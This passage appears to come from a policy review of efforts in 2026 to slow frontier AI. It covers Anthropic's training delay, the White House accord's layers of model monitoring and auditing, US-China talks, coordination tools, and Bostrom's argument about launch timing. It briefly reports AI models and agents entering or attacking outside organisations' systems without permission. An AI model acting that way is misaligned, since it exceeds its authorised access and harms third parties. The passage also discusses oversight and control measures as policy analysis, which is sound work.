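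Critics doubt that Anthropic should lead a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay. A slowdown that kept everyone in their current position would benefit the leader. Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this was not "a genuine call to slow down". The later delay is some evidence against that view, because Anthropic lost time to it.

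In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that the plan isn't ambitious enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal.

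### Other companies and the White House Accord

According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, responded favourably to the September essay. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Like Anthropic's evaluators, they could help verify a slowdown, but their presence doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

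On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

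Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. On December 3, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that January dates for control standards and board reviews will follow. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

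Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures during testing. Mascellino connects these disclosures to the accord's wording on models that hack. The disclosures gave the companies and the government a shared problem that was hard to deny, though this doesn't prove that they caused the agreement.

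The accord improves inspection but does not limit how fast anyone may build more capable AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so their findings would reassure a rival only if the company shared them. But if Congress or the companies later agreed on a limit, the auditors would already be in place to check whether companies kept to it. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law.

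### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the summit agenda. The Center for American Progress hoped the two countries would use the meeting to begin giving research on controlling AI time to catch up.

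The two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). But the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Trump-Xi summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). It isn't clear whether the November dialogue achieved anything.

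The governments promised to communicate but did not agree to slow down, and nothing enforces their promise except their own interest in avoiding a crisis. The channel could still be valuable. If an AI system built in one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials could ask whether the attack was an accident before they retaliated. Under a future agreement, they could use the same channel to investigate a false alarm.

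Experts disagree about what the talks should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the former US official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The article itself argues against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. Limits would do more to reduce race pressure, but each side would have to know the other was keeping to them. Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this remark to argue for better verification.

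### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader group of countries to agree on principles. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to ensure humans always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

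The proposal does not yet bind anyone. Independent checks could make it stronger than a statement of principle if governments let foreign inspectors carry them out. An AI mediator might help G20 members agree on the wording, but that would bring restraint closer only if the text included a limit that inspectors could check.

### Did AI tools help to bring any of this about?

Amodei, officials and reporters attribute these events to accidents, fear of self-improving AI, pressure from employees and ordinary diplomacy. None of their explanations involves an AI mediator, a negotiating agent or an AI inspector. Staff may well have used chatbots to draft texts or prepare for meetings without mentioning it, so this doesn't prove that AI played no part. But there is no evidence from 2026 that coordination tools produced restraint.

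Companies could use the new audits to test one of the tools. They could plant harmless evidence of rule-breaking in their records, give half the audit teams an AI to help them search, and compare how much each team finds, how quickly, and at what cost. Gan's model suggests that this cost could determine how long a pause lasts.

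## Weighing the strategy against the demand for stronger AI

Coordination tools are themselves AI products, and Project Deal gave one reason why people who rely on them might keep wanting stronger ones.

### An arms race between agents

Suppose a buyer and a seller both use a basic AI agent. A better one costs $1 more per deal and moves the price by $2.50 in its owner's favour. If only the seller upgrades, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer loses $2.50. The buyer then upgrades too, which moves the price back. Each is now $1 worse off than at the start, and the developer has $2 more to spend on its next model. Neither side benefits from going back alone, because it would save $1 but lose $2.50 on the price.

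This incentive is weaker when a better model doesn't reliably win. In Liang and Xu's simulations, the stronger model did not always get the larger share, so a company might sometimes gain more by improving its agent's instructions than by using a stronger model.

When both sides share one mediator, upgrading it can't favour either of them, so they would pay for a better one only if it found deals worth more to both. Each side could still use a private AI to work out what to tell the mediator, and they would then compete through those AIs instead. Simple rules leave less room for this. If the mediator only announces a fixed price that both sides can take or leave, a cleverer adviser can't get either side a better price.

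Equal access also helps, though a richer party could still run its agent for longer. Qureshi wants these tools to be widely available because groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could otherwise gain an illegitimate advantage. But the US and China are unlikely to trust the same model or to share their best ones. The competition between agents would therefore be hardest to prevent in the negotiations that matter most to the AI race.

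Companies already buy stronger models to write code and do research, so using models for bargaining would probably add little to total demand at first. It could add more if governments came to believe that the side with the better model would get better terms in a treaty.

Success at improving cooperation could also increase demand for stronger AI. Bostrom lists help with avoiding war among the benefits of superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help countries monitor arms control agreements. If today's AI mediators impress people, better cooperation could become another reason to build stronger AI, alongside medical cures.

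### Speeding up AI in general

Money and know-how from these projects could also spread to the rest of AI. Forethought expects little spillover from negotiation tools but is more concerned about tools that automate research, since methods that work in one field may help automate others. For those tools, it would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later.

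Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra month of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. A negotiation tool that brought dangerous AI forward by two days would add 0.02 points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented slightly more than that. A research tool that brought dangerous AI forward by three months would have to make up for 0.9 points.

Qureshi adds that any extra hype would be tiny beside the billions of dollars companies already invest in AGI, and that builders can choose safer applications. A forecasting tool might improve an AI's ability to plan, for example, while a fact-checker seems much less risky. By this standard, negotiating agents look worse than Forethought's argument suggests. They must plan against an opponent and persuade people, and both skills would make a misaligned system more dangerous even if the tools had no effect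 on the general pace of AI.

The opposite worry is that these projects will make no difference, because companies will build the tools anyway. Forethought accepts that companies may soon overtake a project, or that better AI may make it obsolete, as deep learning did with older translation software. It recommends work that companies neglect and that will outlast the current models, such as collecting good data. Qureshi gives the example of forecasting, where traders will pay for predictions about markets but few customers will pay for predictions about other things.

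The same reasoning favours verification tools over negotiating agents. Many businesses would pay for an agent that gets them better prices. But a tool for inspecting a rival's data centre has few customers until a treaty is close, and by then it may be too late to start building it.

### Whether the tools will arrive in time

Some forecasts leave very little time. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months, when avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause.

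These dates depend on assumptions that are hard to test. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the project's model and gets February 2029. The difference comes mostly from assuming that AI improves slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in the real world. If that skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the adapted model gives June 2027.

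Even a finished technology can take years to reach people. Qureshi points out that scientists had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines did not arrive until late 2020. If Jurkovic is right, a mediator that needs three years to win governments' trust will be too late.

Douglas answered an earlier version of this objection in the discussion of *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. Douglas argued that society could already get much more out of existing models, and that Claude 4, a 2025 model, might be good enough for any tool that everybody needs. Tools for international coordination or for overseeing AI companies might require stronger AI, but only a few people would have to adopt them. Society would also only need to reach a tipping point at which it was wise enough to keep improving, rather than solve everything at once. Douglas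 conceded that the plan fails if AI advances very fast.

One commenter was doubtful because of the internet's mixed record. The commenter suggested that someone in 1980 who heard about the internet and a model like Claude 4 would have expected the internet to do more for coordination. The internet made some things better and others worse, and the commenter expected much the same from current AI. The commenter was more hopeful about AI that surpassed the best human negotiators and politicians, but noted that it might be hard to show that such a system wasn't subtly helping its developer.

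Douglas agreed that current models will have both effects by default, but saw some advantages over the internet. The heads of AI companies worry about causing extinction, whereas the head of a social media company may be content with a product that is bad for the world. Power over AI is also concentrated, so a tool that helped a few decision-makers could matter a lot.

If the strategy requires superhuman negotiators, the tools may arrive at about the same time as the danger, because AI that could outdo the best diplomats might also be able to automate AI research. But it isn't clear that mediators are limited by a lack of intelligence. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits a brilliant mediator as much as an ordinary one, and greater intelligence won't help an inspector find chips in a building they can't enter. Weaker tools could already help with the parts of an agreement that depend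 on reading, drafting and searching records.

### How much restraint would have to grow

The AI Futures Project's modelling, which Lifland reported on December 1, suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed a training run but not the research that improves its models.

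Waiting periods would do more. Amodei proposes that when a company develops a much more capable model, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland gives the project's own estimates:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
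|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. They also come from the same project's modelling, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that a 60-day wait gains only about four months because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

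In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A year is about 150 times as long as the delay from Anthropic's decision. At Gould and Bostock's rate of 2.1 days gained for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days, and probably longer, because the 60-day wait gained less per day than the 14-day one. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is 12 years later than Jurkovic's forecast, or more than 1,700 times the effect of the training delay.

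No company could wait that long alone when its lead is only a few months, so an agreement would be most valuable here. But its terms matter as much as how many companies sign it. If a mediator persuaded every leading company to delay its next training run by six weeks, and they all did, research would continue in the meantime, so they might gain only a few days. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

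More time also isn't always worth having. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger still ahead, which another month of safety research can reduce, with the danger from existing systems while a developer waits. Suppose the danger still ahead is 10 percent and existing systems add 0.1 percentage points of risk in a month. If a month of research would remove a twentieth of the danger ahead, or 0.5 points, waiting is worthwhile. If it would remove only a hundredth, or 0.1 points, the two effects cancel out. The comparison assumes that the developer later resumes at the same pace. If it has more computing power by then, it would move faster and lose some of the benefit.

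### Helping the wrong people to cooperate

A tool that helps people keep agreements can also help them keep bad ones. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or a small group plan a coup. AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. Even a pact to slow AI development resembles a cartel, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. The two differ in their purpose and in whether outsiders can examine their terms.

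Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. Forethought fears a race to extort opponents with credible threats, and also that humanity could lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them.

Qureshi replies that few people have truly malicious intentions, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or a failure to find a better solution. Even if this is true, a coup needs only a few people, and companies can fix prices for profit without being malicious. Qureshi's other reply, that wide access would stop any one group from gaining a dangerous advantage, is stronger. It works less well against secret plots, because people can't organise against something they don't know about.

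Forethought's answer is to build "defence-favoured" tools, versions that do more to protect people than to help anyone harm them, though it says it isn't yet confident which versions those are. One way to judge a tool is by whose main difficulty it eases. Plotters are few and struggle mainly to trust one another in secret, while the public struggles mainly because of its size. A facilitator that helps thousands of people organise openly therefore favours the public, while a tool that lets five people privately prove their loyalty to one another favours plotters. Forethought's own ideas include a system that would let citizens check on their institutions without exposing sensitive information.

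Rival AI companies need confidentiality to negotiate and verify a slowdown, but confidentiality could also hide an agreement to raise prices. A possible compromise is to keep their trade secrets private but require them to show a competition authority the agreement's terms and who signed it. The authority could then allow a pact to limit AI research but block one to raise prices. Disclosure wouldn't help if the government itself was plotting to seize power.

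Another commenter on Douglas's post warned that, even without secrecy, the tools might produce a few factions that are peaceful and well coordinated internally but "at each other's throats". A country that used AI to settle its domestic disputes could find it easier to fund a national race to superintelligence. To reduce race pressure, the tools have to improve cooperation between rivals more than they improve each rival's ability to compete.

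### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The other pressure for stronger AI comes from its benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 if it cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, launching immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching, as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years.

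Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). If both death rates stay constant, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy when safety research reduces *p* each year by more than:

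*m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

When *p* is 20 percent, this is about 1.9 percentage points a year. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is in about 3.2 years, when the risk has fallen to just under 10 percent. After that, a person is more likely to die during another year of waiting than to be saved by the extra research.

Bostrom gets a similar pattern from more detailed models. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon removes the need to wait, and waiting achieves little when research is very slow. He prefers a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, in which developers would move quickly towards AGI, then pause briefly before full deployment, when they could run safety tests on the actual system. This conflicts with the strong version of the coordination strategy,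 in which developers would hold back before such a system exists.

Someone who also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out, would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. Among people alive today, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. But the old and the sick may not agree. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, finds Bostrom's conclusion "abhorrent" and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before reaching 65.

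Bostrom says that the models alone don't support any particular policy. A pause could drive research into secret programmes or lead to accusations of cheating, though verification might reduce both problems. A pause could also become permanent, or require a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian, and better verification might make those outcomes more likely. Bostrom is more open to limited deals. If the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle.

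### What people could have without superintelligence

There are options besides superintelligence and stagnation. Narrower AI systems could help scientists find treatments without having the autonomy and general ability that make superintelligence hard to control. Better tools for reasoning and cooperation could also make people less likely to misjudge the risks and benefits of superintelligence if they decided to build it later.

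Bostrom accepts part of this argument. Effective anti-ageing treatments that didn't need AGI would reduce the harm from waiting, and so could justify a longer delay. In the example above, doubling the average remaining life from 40 years to 80 would move the best launch date from 3.2 to 6.2 years away. Medical progress from safer AI could relieve benefit pressure, though on these assumptions it would extend the wait by only a few years.

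Cooperation alone could deliver some of what people want from stronger AI. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis, but many of the people who die of it go untreated. Governments could prevent these deaths by agreeing on who pays for the drugs and who delivers them. They could also share vaccines in a pandemic, or avoid a war that both sides would regret. In each case, somebody knows what would help, and the obstacle is getting people to do it.

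Cooperation can't supply knowledge that nobody has, such as how to restore the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. It can still speed up the search, for example if drug companies share the results of failed trials so that others don't repeat them. But a family waiting for a cure could reasonably say that this is too slow.

People can believe in AI's benefits and still support a slower pace. In one essay, Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also calls for companies to slow down and says that progress "will still seem fast". People who share his view might accept a modest delay, but a delay until 2040 would be much harder for them to accept.

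### Regulation, company pauses and safety research

People who want to reduce the danger from advanced AI can also work on regulation, persuade companies to pause, or do safety research. These approaches differ in how soon they could work and in whose consent they need:

| Approach | How soon it could work | Whose consent it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination tools | Facilitators work now, but confidential inspection needs more research | Nobody's to build them, but every party's to use them | Some gains in experiments, but no known case of slower AI development |
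| Regulation | Within months if a government acts quickly | A government's, but not each company's | Governments can require disclosure, but limits on the pace are still proposals |
| Company pauses | Immediately | The company's own leaders | A six-week training delay, worth a few days |
| Safety research | Already under way, with no known finishing date | No rival's | Progress on current models, but no plan for superintelligence |

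Unlike a mediator, regulation can bind a company that would rather race. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down and would need little time to set up the rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 AI company employees, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress. These views seem to conflict, but both could be right, because the US government might be able to slow its own companies but have no reliable way to check whether China had done the same.

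Political consent may be harder to get than legal authority. Jurkovic recommends lobbying California for a law or executive order within a year, but at the federal level puts more hope in a response to an incident about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Lifland supports the first three but thinks a 60- to 90-day waiting period is only a first step.

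A company can pause on its own. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but a longer pause needs an agreement or a law. Under Lifland's proposed pause, the United States would resume research if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, but only as slowly as it could without losing.

Coordination tools look weak as a substitute for these approaches because they can't compel anyone, and nobody has shown that they can secure more than voluntary agreement. They are more promising as a complement, especially where no government has authority over all the parties. If timelines are as short as Jurkovic thinks, measurement and verification deserve priority over mediation. Jurkovic recommends that technical researchers measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies use their computing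 power. Regulators enforcing a law and rivals deciding whether to trust a pact would both need those measurements.

Much of the tools' value also depends on safety research. If research lowers the risk by 4 percentage points a year, an agreement that delays stronger AI by six months lowers the risk by about 2 points. If research has stalled, the same agreement postpones the danger without reducing it.
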